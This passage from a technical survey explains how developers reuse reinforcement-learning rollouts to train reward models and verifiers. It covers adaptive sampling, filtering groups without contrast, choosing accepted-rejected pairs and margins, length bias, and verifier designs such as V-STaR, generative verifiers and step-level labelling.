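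These results are compatible. In reinforcement learning, a policy trains on the same problems many times, and a larger group of rollouts per problem makes each update less noisy and rare successes more likely to appear. A verifier trains on a fixed set of outputs and then judges answers to new prompts, so variety among the prompts probably matters more than the number of outputs for each. A developer who reuses rollouts from a reinforcement learning run will often have more rollouts per problem than a verifier needs.

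### Sampling in stages

Any fixed group size wastes outputs when prompts vary in difficulty. A prompt with a pass rate of $p = 0.5$ needs five outputs for a better than 90% chance of a mixed group, while one with $p = 0.05$ needs 45. Developers rarely know the pass rates in advance, but they can sample a few outputs, check them, and continue only with the prompts that need more.

*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates four outputs per prompt, then four more only if the first four are all wrong. It generated an average of 5.7 outputs per prompt with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.7 with an 8-billion-parameter one, instead of a fixed eight. For the smaller model, generation time fell from 250 seconds per step to about 200. Average scores on four mathematics benchmarks were 0.9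 and 1.3 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, but the method also reuses old correct answers, which may account for some of the gain.

This rule suits a policy that mainly needs correct answers, but it is much less suited to collecting pairs. In the example, it would need about 50,800 rollouts instead of 80,000 and still give about 5,300 mixed groups, but the number of pairs would fall from 72,000 to about 21,500 because most groups would stop at four outputs. Easy prompts would be affected most, since the system stops once it has a success, even if it has no failure to pair with it. Stopping on success also inflates the apparent pass rate. For prompts with a true rate of 5%, the average group would show 7% accepted.

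The balanced version of Xiong and colleagues' stopping rule keeps sampling until a prompt has enough correct and enough incorrect outputs, or until it reaches a limit of 32, and then keeps four outputs for the update. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 47.6% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, about the same as with GRPO at 16 outputs per prompt (47.3%), while generating roughly eight to ten per prompt. Each step took 2.8 times as long as GRPO with only four outputs, or 1.6 times as long with a 7-billion-parameter model. The overhead fell as the smaller model improved, then rose again after about 300 steps because incorrect outputs had become rare and took more sampling to find.

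The arithmetic explains why. Sampling one output at a time, the expected number of draws until a prompt has both an accepted and a rejected output is

$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - 1$$

The expected number of draws needed to get both a pass and a fail is 3 at $p = 0.5$ and about 20 at $p = 0.05$ or $0.95$. Making every group in the example mixed would take about 132,000 rollouts, 120,000 of them on the hard and easy prompts. It is therefore sensible to limit the number of draws. On hard prompts, a limit also helps keep out the checker's false acceptances, which a system will collect if it samples until something passes, as the section on marking outputs explained.

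### Filtering out groups without contrast

Another approach keeps the group size fixed and replaces useless groups. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards every group whose outputs are all correct or all wrong, and samples new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. When the developers added this method, called dynamic sampling, to their other changes, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42% to 50%, and the model reached a given score in fewer training steps.

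Fewer steps don't necessarily mean less computation, because each step needs more rollouts. *DAPO* argues that the extra time can be small, since a few very long outputs often determine how long generation takes. Other measurements are less encouraging:

- In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a project on judging image quality, 15.75% of groups had no contrast. Filtering removed them and improved accuracy, but it required about 1.87 times as many rollouts and 39.5% more training time, so the developers went back to GRPO.
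- In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the filter sampled 1,536 prompts per step to train on 512, and generation took about 500 seconds. Their staged method matched its benchmark scores with 3.6 to 4.2 times fewer outputs.
- Bay and Yearick found that the filter needed 3.5 times as many samples in a simulated run, though that simulation represented each prompt by a single adjustable probability and involved no language model.

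Some systems avoid part of this extra generation. *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) skips prompts predicted to be uninformative before generating any outputs for them. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) generates no replacements for discarded groups. It trains on the remaining mixed groups and fills its last small training batch by repeating those with the highest pass rates. The repeats add no new data, so anyone storing these batches to train a verifier should remove the duplicates.

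No filter can help when the policy almost never succeeds. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) reports an extreme case with 1,024 difficult visual Sudoku puzzles, where 99.7% of groups had no contrast because every rollout in them was wrong. Larger groups didn't solve the problem, but training on easier puzzles first reduced the share without contrast to 54.7%.

Filtering also makes hard prompts look easier than they are. With eight outputs and a pass rate of 5%, the average group has 0.4 accepted outputs, but the average mixed group has 1.19, so a dataset of only mixed groups would have a pass rate of 15%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes a related effect on the policy. Removing the groups that have no effect on training strengthens the push away from wrong outputs far more than the push towards correct ones, because those groups contain most of the wrong outputs to a hard prompt but almost none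 of the correct ones.

### What groups without contrast still supply

The policy has already generated the groups that a filter discards, and the checker has marked them. In the example, these are about 4,010 groups containing 32,100 outputs, or 40% of the batch, split about equally between accepted and rejected. All of these outputs can train a verifier, although none can form a same-prompt pair. They are also the only source of examples from prompts that the policy always solves or always fails.

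They do have two weaknesses. The marks in an all-rejected group are more suspect than most, as with the faulty coding tests described earlier. And a verifier can predict the marks in these groups from the difficulty of the prompt, without judging the answer. In the example, a verifier that rejected every output to a hard prompt, accepted every output to an easy one and guessed on the rest would be right 77% of the time. It would be useless for best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same prompt. This shortcut fails in a mixed group because the same prompt has both marks, so a verifier needs many mixed groups even though its loss doesn't require pairs.

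Comparing outputs across prompts could turn some of the leftover outputs into training data for a reward model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that such comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons, especially when the outputs to each prompt were very similar. In those experiments, however, another reward model served as the annotator and scored every output on one scale. A checker's marks contain less information. An accepted answer to an easy problem and a rejected answer to a hard one may differ mainly in the problem, and a reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to reward easy prompts. Standard DPO can't use these comparisons because it requires both outputs to answer the same prompt.

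Stored outputs from an earlier version of the policy avoid that difficulty. When every new output to a prompt is wrong, Zhang and colleagues replace one with a correct answer to the same prompt from a previous training step, if one exists. After the first pass through the data, they made this substitution for about 10% of prompts, and the share of groups with no correct answer fell from about 30% to below 20%. A pair made this way combines outputs from two deployments, so they may differ in style as well as correctness.

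## Which accepted output should be paired with which rejected one?

A group with three accepted and five rejected outputs contains fifteen accepted-rejected pairs. A developer can train on all of them or pick a few. The choice determines which differences between outputs the model learns from, and affects how many pairs are mislabelled and how easily the model can learn to recognise something other than quality, such as length.

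### Why both outputs answer the same prompt

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair. If both outputs answer the same prompt, whatever the prompt alone adds to their scores cancels, so the reward model can't reduce its loss by learning that some prompts are easy. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. One output has the features (1, 1) and the other has (1, 0). Only the difference, (0, 1), enters the loss, so the comparison contains no information about the weight of the first feature.

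Anything else the two outputs share also cancels, including patterns typical of the policy that wrote them. If every rollout in a batch begins by restating the problem, no pair from that batch can show whether restating it helps. Mixing in outputs from other models would provide that contrast but would introduce other problems.

Unlike DPO, a reward model can also learn from comparisons between outputs for different prompts. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao note that their results extend easily to this case.

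### One group of eight, paired several ways

Suppose a checker has accepted outputs A, B and C, and a reward model or judge has also scored all eight:

| Output | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Mark | accepted | accepted | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |

The labelling scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.54. When developers select pairs by margin, they mean the difference between the two outputs' labelling scores, which stays fixed as the model trains, unlike the margin in the loss.

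| Scheme | Pairs from this group | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of scores | 28 | 1.96 |
| Every accepted against every rejected | 15 | 2.40 |
| Best against each of the others | 7 | 2.29 |
| Best against one chosen at random | 1 | 2.29 |
| Best against worst | 1 (A, H) | 5.00 |
| One standard deviation above the mean against one below | 1 (B, G) | 3.00 |

Of the 28 pairs, 13 rank two accepted outputs or two rejected ones, so they are available only because a scorer ranked the outputs.

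In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) generated eight solutions to each of 450 problems and paired the best one with each of the other seven. This gave 3,150 pairs, compared with 12,600 if they had used every possible pair. They argue that the 21 pairs dropped per problem would train the policy to order mediocre solutions, when it only needs to learn which one is best. Such pairs are more useful for a reward model, which may later have to rank mediocre outputs. The eight solutions came from one base model, but each prompt asked for a different strategy, so they varied more than ordinary repeated samples would.

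Choosing outputs at fixed points in the score distribution makes little difference in a group this small. The outputs closest to two standard deviations above and below the mean are A and H, which are also the best and the worst. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of eight is on average 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 is about 2.7 below it. Only a large group is therefore likely to have an output near two standard deviations below the mean that isn't also the worst.

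A developer can also skip pairs and train on the whole ranking. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of the eight, then the best of the remaining seven, and so on. With $r_1$ as the score of the output in first place, the probability of the observed ranking is

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{i=1}^{7} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{8} e^{r_j}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. A reward model that gave A to H the scores above would assign this order a probability of about 1%, compared with 1 in 40,320 if the order were chosen at random. With two outputs, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

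### Keeping every pair from a ranking

To train the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to rank four to nine outputs per prompt. It then split each ranking into all possible pairs. When OpenAI shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each output belongs to eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text eight times in one pass, spread over many updates.

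To fix this, they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same update, which also saves computation. For the group above, the reward model scores each of the eight outputs once, whereas 28 separate pairs would need 56 scorings.

Even without overfitting, splitting rankings into pairs, which statisticians call rank-breaking, can lead to the wrong scores. An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true scores as the data grow. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes the condition, proved in earlier work, for consistency under the Plackett-Luce model. If an output is paired with any output ranked below it, it must be paired with every output ranked below it, and these pairs must have equal weight.

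All 28 pairs meet this condition, and so do the seven that compare A with each of the others. Best-against-random meets it on average, since each lower output is equally likely to be the partner. Best-against-worst does not meet it. For example, if three outputs have chances of coming first in the ratio 4:2:1, the strongest should beat the weakest with odds of 4 to 1. But these two form a best-worst pair only when the third output comes between them. The order strongest, middle, weakest has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, and the reverse order has probability 1/7 × 2/6 = 1/21. The pairs therefore show odds of 8 to 1, and a reward model trained on them ranks the outputs correctly but overestimates the gap between them.

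Pairing the top three outputs of a ranking with the bottom five also breaks the rule, because A meets D but never B. Fortunately, a checker doesn't normally work by ranking. If it marks each output separately, and outputs $i$ and $j$ pass with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, the odds that $i$ passes and $j$ fails, as opposed to the reverse, are

$$\frac{p_i(1-p_j)}{p_j(1-p_i)} = \frac{p_i/(1-p_i)}{p_j/(1-p_j)}$$

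This is the Bradley-Terry form, where an output's score is the logarithm of its odds of passing. Using every accepted-rejected pair from a checker therefore doesn't distort the scores in this way.

When full rankings are available, a loss on the whole ranking uses them more efficiently than a loss on all pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved that under the Plackett-Luce model, with a reward that is linear in known features, both losses converge on the true reward, but the whole-ranking estimate has smaller variance with enough data. That advantage depends on the rankings following the Plackett-Luce model. In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) assume much less about the annotator's errors, allowing bell-shaped noise and many other kinds. Their algorithm splits full rankings into pairs and recovers the order from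 nearly the smallest possible number of rankings. Halving the gap between outputs' scores makes the number of rankings needed to order them correctly about four times as large.

They also show that learning the order is harder when the annotator names only the winner, because an output that rarely wins leaves little evidence of its rank. With the scores above, H would come first about once in 364 rankings. This matters for products that offer several outputs and record only which one the user picked. However, the proof concerns a fixed set of items that people rank repeatedly. A stored rollout is usually ranked once at most, so a reward model has to generalise from similar outputs.

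### Best against worst

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, added best-worst pairs to a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a base preference model on half of the comparisons. An 11-billion-parameter policy then generated 64 summaries for each post in the other half, and they used the base model in a tournament to find the best and worst. They then trained a new reward model on equal amounts of human and synthetic pairs.

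| Synthetic pairs added | Agreement with human comparisons | Win rate of the best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random outputs, ordered by the base model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The reward model picked one summary from 64, and the win rate measures how often a separate rater preferred that summary to one from the original policy. Most summaries in the human comparisons came from other models, so the win rate is probably the better guide to how the reward model performs on this policy's outputs. Best-against-random pairing improved the win rate even though agreement with the human comparisons fell.

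Pace and colleagues attribute much of the gain to more accurate labels. The base model agreed with people on only 72.5% of ordinary pairs, but it made fewer mistakes when the two summaries were far apart. They prove that if the base model's estimate of every preference probability is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, a best-worst pair has the right order with a probability of at least $1 - 2\epsilon$ as N grows. A scorer that is accurate on most outputs but badly wrong on a few doesn't satisfy this assumption, and choosing the extremes of a large group is likely to select those few (see the section on marking outputs). The researchers checked whether performance declined as N grew for this reason, and saw no decline up to N = 64.

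A larger group doesn't make a checker's marks more accurate, so this argument for best-worst pairs applies mainly when the labels come from a noisy scorer. The gains were also smaller on datasets where the base model was less accurate.

### What a reward model learns from best-of-N pairs

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what score these pairs teach. A policy writes N outputs, and an oracle that makes no mistakes picks the best. In the simplest version, the rejected output is a fresh, independent sample from the same policy. The reward that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss is then

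$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{BoN}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $P_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$, $P_{\text{BoN}}$ is the probability that $y$ is the best of N, and $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the policy's outputs that are no better than $y$. When each individual output is rare, the formula is close to $(N-1)\log F(y)$ plus a constant.

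The learned score therefore reflects an output's percentile among the policy's own attempts at the prompt. It puts outputs in the right order, but it stretches the bottom of the scale and compresses the top. At N = 8, the margin is 4.1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and 0.67 between the 90th and 99th. If a different policy had written the outputs, an equally good answer could have a different percentile and a different score.

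In practice, the rejected output comes from the same N candidates as the best one. The accepted output is then always the better of the two, so a reward model can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, and no finite set of scores is optimal. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores have a fixed limit, the best achievable reward still approaches the corresponding formula as N grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/(N-1)$ when the best output is paired with a random one, and exponentially when it is paired with the worst.

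Increasing N widens the margins roughly in proportion, so it takes a larger estimation error to flip the order. At N = 2, the margin between the 90th and the 50th percentile would be only 0.59. But increasing N also makes the comparisons less varied, because nearly all of them involve an output from the very top. With a large N and a random rejected output, the comparisons pair the best output with each of the others. If the rejected output is instead the worst of N, they pair only the best with the worst, and the data don't show how two middling outputs compare.

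The paper measures this variety by a quantity called connectivity:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are two possible reward models, and $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ are the margins they give to a pair. If two reward models can agree closely on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs, $\lambda$ is small, and the training data isn't enough to tell which one is right. In the paper's accuracy bound, the error term is proportional to $1/(N^2\lambda)$. $N^2$ grows quadratically, while $\lambda$ depends on a term that shrinks exponentially with N. The error term also falls as the number of pairs rises, so a developer with few pairs gains most from a larger N.

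Experiments on synthetic data matched this prediction. With few pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy, but with 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well as the larger settings. At 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

The researchers then had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat prompts, and used a strong existing reward model as the oracle. They trained only the final layer of the new reward model. Training on 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs at N = 2, but the smaller N required half as many outputs (16,384 rather than 32,768). Unlike in the synthetic test, a small N never gave higher accuracy than a large one with the same number of pairs. Pairing the best output with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one when there were few pairs, and about equally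 well when there were many.

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a developer should use a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generation is the bottleneck. Stored rollouts have already been generated, and an automatic scorer can label all of them. The example batch of 10,000 groups of eight could supply 10,000 best-of-8 pairs or, if the developer splits each group into four sets of two, 40,000 best-of-2 pairs. The results favour the 40,000, provided that several pairs on one prompt are nearly as useful as pairs on different prompts. Hou and colleagues found that more questions help more than additional answers, which gives some reason to doubt this.

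### Shaping the source distribution

The formula also shows that the margin between two outputs depends on how many of the policy's outputs fall between them in quality. A developer can widen a particular margin by adding outputs of intermediate quality or giving stored ones more weight. Pukdee and colleagues tested this at N = 4 by making outputs in a chosen score range more or less common before selecting the pairs.

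- On safety prompts, the reward model has to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. Adding low-scoring outputs helped most, and adding high-scoring ones clearly hurt.
- On grade-school mathematics, the test pairs set a correct solution against the highest-scoring incorrect one. Adding high-scoring outputs hurt, and removing some from the middle of the distribution helped.
- On general chat prompts, adding outputs from the middle or the top lowered accuracy, while removing some of them raised it.

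The safety result confirms the theory most clearly. According to the theory, training for mathematics should use more outputs between plausible errors and correct solutions, yet removing the middle of the distribution helped. The explanation given is that the policy was already strong, so most of its outputs scored about as high as the correct solutions in the test. That is reasonable, but it depends on knowing the scores of the test pairs. A developer without such a test set would have had trouble predicting which band to change.

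### How large should the margin be?

Experiments that vary the margin directly appear to contradict one another. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated 200 outputs per prompt from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they picked seven outputs: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These form 21 pairings, and the team used DPO to train a separate policy on each pairing for each model, or 84 policies in all. They compared the policies on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions whose main score corrects for output length.

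In most cases, the best pairing was an output two standard deviations above the mean against one two standard deviations below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.2%, compared with 23.8% before training and 45.2% for the usual method of pairing the best and worst of five. A follow-up with 400 outputs per prompt shows how the result depends on the rejected output when the chosen one is always the highest-scoring:

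| Rejected output | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% |

The table doesn't support Xiao and colleagues' precise claim that the position two standard deviations below the mean is crucial, because the three middle positions differ by less than one percentage point, well within the sampling error of 805 questions. Performance clearly suffers when the rejected output is nearly as good as the chosen one, or when it is the worst of hundreds. Pairing the highest-scoring output with the lowest gave the lowest training loss but worse performance, which the researchers interpret as overfitting. Presumably the worst of 400 attempts often has a glaring fault, and the policy learns little from avoiding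 it.

Their practical shortcut supports the same conclusion. They pair the best of all available samples, as the chosen output, with the worst of five random samples, as the rejected one. On a bell curve, the worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, yet performance mostly kept improving as they raised the number of samples from 5 to 200.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also recommends moderate margins. A 70-billion-parameter judge scored outputs from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs grouped by the difference between their scores. Margins of 2 or 3 points gave an average benchmark score 1.3 points higher than margins of 1, and 5.4 points higher than margins of 4 or more. When the researchers held the margins constant, pairs whose better output scored at least 8 gave a benchmark score 9.4 points higher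 than pairs whose better output scored 6 or less. In the final recipe, requiring moderate margins added only 0.45 points and requiring high scores added 1.36, so the quality of the outputs may matter more than the difference between their scores.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, trained an image generator with DPO on four images per prompt, which form six pairs. The model learned fastest and had the best final results when trained on only the pair with the largest margin. Using all six pairs came second, and using only the smallest-margin pair was worst.

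The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because "largest" means something different in each experiment. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of four outputs are about 2.1 standard deviations apart on average. The distance is 4.7 for 64 outputs and 5.9 for 400. The largest margin among four images is smaller than the four standard deviations between the outputs in Xiao and colleagues' best pairing. Very small margins worked poorly in all three experiments on margins, and very large ones were also harmful in the only two that could produce them.

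Pairs with small margins are poor choices partly because their labels are unreliable. Suppose the scorer's error on each output has a standard deviation of 0.5. In the group of eight, A and B score 0.5 apart, so without other information there is a 24% chance that their true order is reversed. The chance is 8% for C and E, which score 1.0 apart, and negligible for A and H.

The effect of large margins depends on what the pairs are used to train. Pace and colleagues trained a reward model and still saw gains at N = 64, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained as a policy, was already declining at 60 outputs per prompt. One possible reason is that half of the reward model's training pairs were human comparisons, many of them close, so it didn't depend on extreme pairs alone. In *AIR*, large margins also coincided with poor outputs, because the scale ended at 9 and a margin of 4 or more meant that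 the rejected output scored at most 5. Many of the outputs also came from other models.

Some methods don't choose a single margin. Mohsin and colleagues mix margins in the second stage of training, using 45% large-margin pairs, 30% medium and 25% small. Chen and colleagues train on the whole group. With a linear loss instead of the logistic one, summing over all 28 pairs in a group of eight gives the outputs weights of 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7, from best to worst. They then replace these weights with how far each output's score is above or below the group's mean, in standard deviations, as GRPO does, so outputs with nearly equal scores get nearly equal weights. In their comparison, this did better than training on the largest-margin pairs.

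### When length or style gives the answer away

A pairwise loss rewards a model for using any feature that separates the chosen output from the rejected one. If failed rollouts tend to run on until they reach the length limit, a reward model can rank most pairs correctly just by scoring shorter outputs higher. It will then misjudge long correct answers and short wrong ones.

He and colleagues showed that differences in style between paired outputs can harm training. They trained on pairs in which one output came from the policy and the other from an outside model. When either could be the chosen output, the trained policy averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.4 when the policy's output was always chosen, and to 15.9 when it was always rejected, which was below the untrained model's 16.9. All three datasets had the same proportion of policy outputs. The researchers suggest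 that the model learned to recognise the source instead of the quality. When the policy's output was always rejected, training also steadily pushed the policy away from its own way of writing.

Pairs from a single deployment avoid this shortcut because the same policy wrote both outputs. They can still differ in length, formatting or tone, and selecting extreme outputs increases the difference. The judge that Mohsin and colleagues used was told to penalise wordiness, but its scores still had a correlation of 0.23 with length. If scores and lengths are normally distributed and linearly related, the higher-scoring of two random outputs would be longer by 0.26 standard deviations on average. The average gap in length between the best and worst outputs would be 0.65 standard deviations in a group of eight and 1.26 in a group of 200. Using larger groups to get clearer differences in quality therefore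 also increases the differences in length.

The developer can check for length bias by counting how often the chosen output is the longer one. If the share is far from half, the developer can pair each accepted output with the rejected one closest to it in length, or balance the dataset so that the longer output wins about half the time. Matching by length leaves fewer pairs and can also remove useful information, since a wrong answer is sometimes short because it skipped a necessary step.

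When a checker provides the marks, the rejected outputs all have the same mark, so the developer still has to choose among them. A high-scoring rejected output makes the comparison harder, because it probably resembles a correct answer. But it is also the one most likely to be a correct answer that the checker wrongly rejected, so it is worth having a second judge recheck it before training on the pair. Rechecking only these outputs takes far less work than rechecking the whole batch.

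## How is a verifier trained on accepted and rejected outputs?

Choosing which outputs to pair matters for reward models and DPO, but most verifiers train on individual outputs, each marked accepted or rejected, so they need no pairs. The basic method dates from 2021. Later work has mainly changed the source of the accepted and rejected outputs, the form of the verifier's verdict, and whether it checks the whole output or each step.

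### The original recipe

Cobbe and colleagues introduced the method together with GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that later became a standard benchmark. They trained on 7,500 of the problems and tested on the rest. The recipe has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model, the generator, on the human-written solutions for two epochs (passes through the data).
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and mark each one by its final answer, which gives about 750,000 marked solutions.
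3. Train a second language model, the verifier, on these solutions for one epoch.
4. Sample 100 solutions to each test problem, score them with the verifier and return the one with the highest score.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" stopped the generator's training early because a verifier needs varied solutions. When a 6-billion-parameter generator was trained for up to 100 epochs, its single-attempt accuracy kept rising, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. The generator had become overconfident and explored fewer approaches, which leaves a verifier with fewer distinct mistakes to learn from and fewer distinct solutions to choose between. A developer who reuses an existing deployment's rollouts can't shorten the policy's training, but can at least count the distinct solutions in each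 group of rollouts.

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier was an ordinary language model with two extra parameters, which turned its output for one reserved token into a score. They trained it to minimise squared error and found cross-entropy worked about equally well. They also kept training it to predict the text of solutions, which improved its judgments.

By default, the verifier predicted the final mark after every token of the solution. A version that predicted it only at the end learned faster at first but soon overfitted. The researchers suggest that judging unfinished solutions makes the model follow the reasoning instead of memorising the right answers. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, made the end-only version perform about as well, so overfitting probably explains most of the difference.

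The method also needs enough training problems. With a small training set, the verifier gave no improvement over fine-tuning alone, which Cobbe and colleagues again attribute to memorisation. A model can learn the answers to a few hundred problems faster than it can learn to recognise sound reasoning. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

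In another of their experiments, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The researchers infer that the verifier may rely on coarse signs of error in a given generator's solutions, without checking the reasoning thoroughly.

### Rejected outputs from several rounds

Cobbe and colleagues took all their solutions from one lightly trained generator. For V-STaR, Hosseini and colleagues collected solutions over three rounds, with 16 per problem in each. After each round, they added all the new solutions to the verifier's training data and only the correct ones to the generator's, then retrained the generator from the original pretrained model. The generator's mistakes presumably become harder to spot as it improves, so the verifier trains on more difficult examples.

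The gain over earlier methods was larger in mathematics (6 to 17 percentage points) than in coding (4 to 12). To measure what the rounds contributed, the researchers also tested a one-round version that drew all 48 solutions per problem from the first generator. The three-round version did better with the same number of rollouts. A fourth round added only 0.3 points on a set of short Python tasks. The three rounds are deployments of successively better policies, so a developer with a single batch should expect the smaller gain of the one-round version.

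Unlike most verifiers, the one in V-STaR is trained on pairs, each containing a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. Hosseini and colleagues trained a model on these pairs with the DPO loss, then ranked new solutions by the probability the model assigned to them. The DPO loss trains the ratio of this probability to the one assigned by a reference model, but the ranking uses only the trained model's probability. Longer text normally has a lower probability, so the ranking may favour short solutions.

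In their comparison, the DPO verifier beat one trained in Cobbe and colleagues' style, which stopped benefiting from extra candidates after four on GSM8K. However, they trained both with LoRA, which reduces compute by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices. This restriction may hurt the older method more, which could explain the result. The DPO verifier also lost its ability to write solutions after relatively few updates, so it couldn't double as the generator.

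### Verifiers that answer in words

A language model can also give its verdict as a word. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, followed each problem and solution with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and trained the model to produce the right word. They used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Shum and colleagues also take the probability of "No" into account:

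$$v(x,y) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})} = \sigma\big(\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})\big)$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.2 and all other words 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, compared with 0.6 if the probability of "yes" is used directly. A trained verifier puts nearly all the probability on "yes" and "no", so the two scores barely differ.

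This direct form performed about as well as a verifier with a numerical output, or slightly better. Performance improved more when the verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In one of the paper's examples, a man pays $10 each for two streaming services, less a 20% discount, and the solution includes $8 for the pair instead of $16. A numerical verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the verifier that reasoned in writing found the mistake and scored the solution 0.0015.

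To learn to write checks, a verifier needs examples of them as well as marks. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write the checks and kept those whose verdict matched the mark. This filter is weak on its own, because a check whose verdict is a guess has a 50% chance of passing. So they also showed Gemini a correct solution to the same problem as it wrote each check, which made the checks much better training data. Any solution with the right final answer can serve as this reference. If a group contains both accepted and rejected outputs, the accepted ones can therefore be used to check the rejected ones, but a group in which every output failed has no reference.

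A 9-billion-parameter verifier choosing among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. Although the verifier was trained only on grade-school problems, it also raised accuracy on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, from 28% to 44.6%. On college mathematics, accuracy was 56.1% with this verifier and 53.0% with a numerical verifier.

For these results, the generative verifier wrote 32 checks per solution and averaged them. With 32 candidate solutions, that is 1,024 checks per problem, whereas a numerical verifier reads each candidate once. On MATH, the generative verifier matched the numerical one's best-of-32 accuracy with a sixth as many solutions, but five solutions would still take 160 written checks. On college mathematics, though, one check per solution was enough to beat the numerical verifier.

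The generative verifiers also outperformed DPO verifiers, and their direct form performed about as well as numerical verifiers. This casts doubt on Hosseini and colleagues' conclusion that DPO is the better way to train a verifier. A developer can therefore probably train on all the marked outputs, including those from groups that yield no pairs, without losing accuracy.

### Labelling each step by continuing it

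A mark on a whole output doesn't show where a rejected solution went wrong. A verifier that scores each step, called a process reward model, needs a label for every step. People can provide these labels, but this is very expensive. An automatic method cuts the solution off after each step, has a model finish it several times from there, and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Qian and colleagues, whose experiment appeared in the section on marking outputs, did this at only one late point in each rollout.

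If $c$ of $K$ continuations reach the right answer, the two usual labels are

$$\text{soft label} = \frac{c}{K}, \qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. *Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) used hard labels from eight continuations per step to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. When choosing among 256 solutions from three large models, its step verifier was 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points more accurate than a whole-output verifier on GSM8K, and 1.7 to 4.1 points more accurate on MATH. The advantage was larger on MATH probably because its solutions have more steps.

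In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar method called MiPS, which uses soft labels. MiPS outperformed a whole-output verifier by 0.7 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MATH and 0.9 on short Python tasks.

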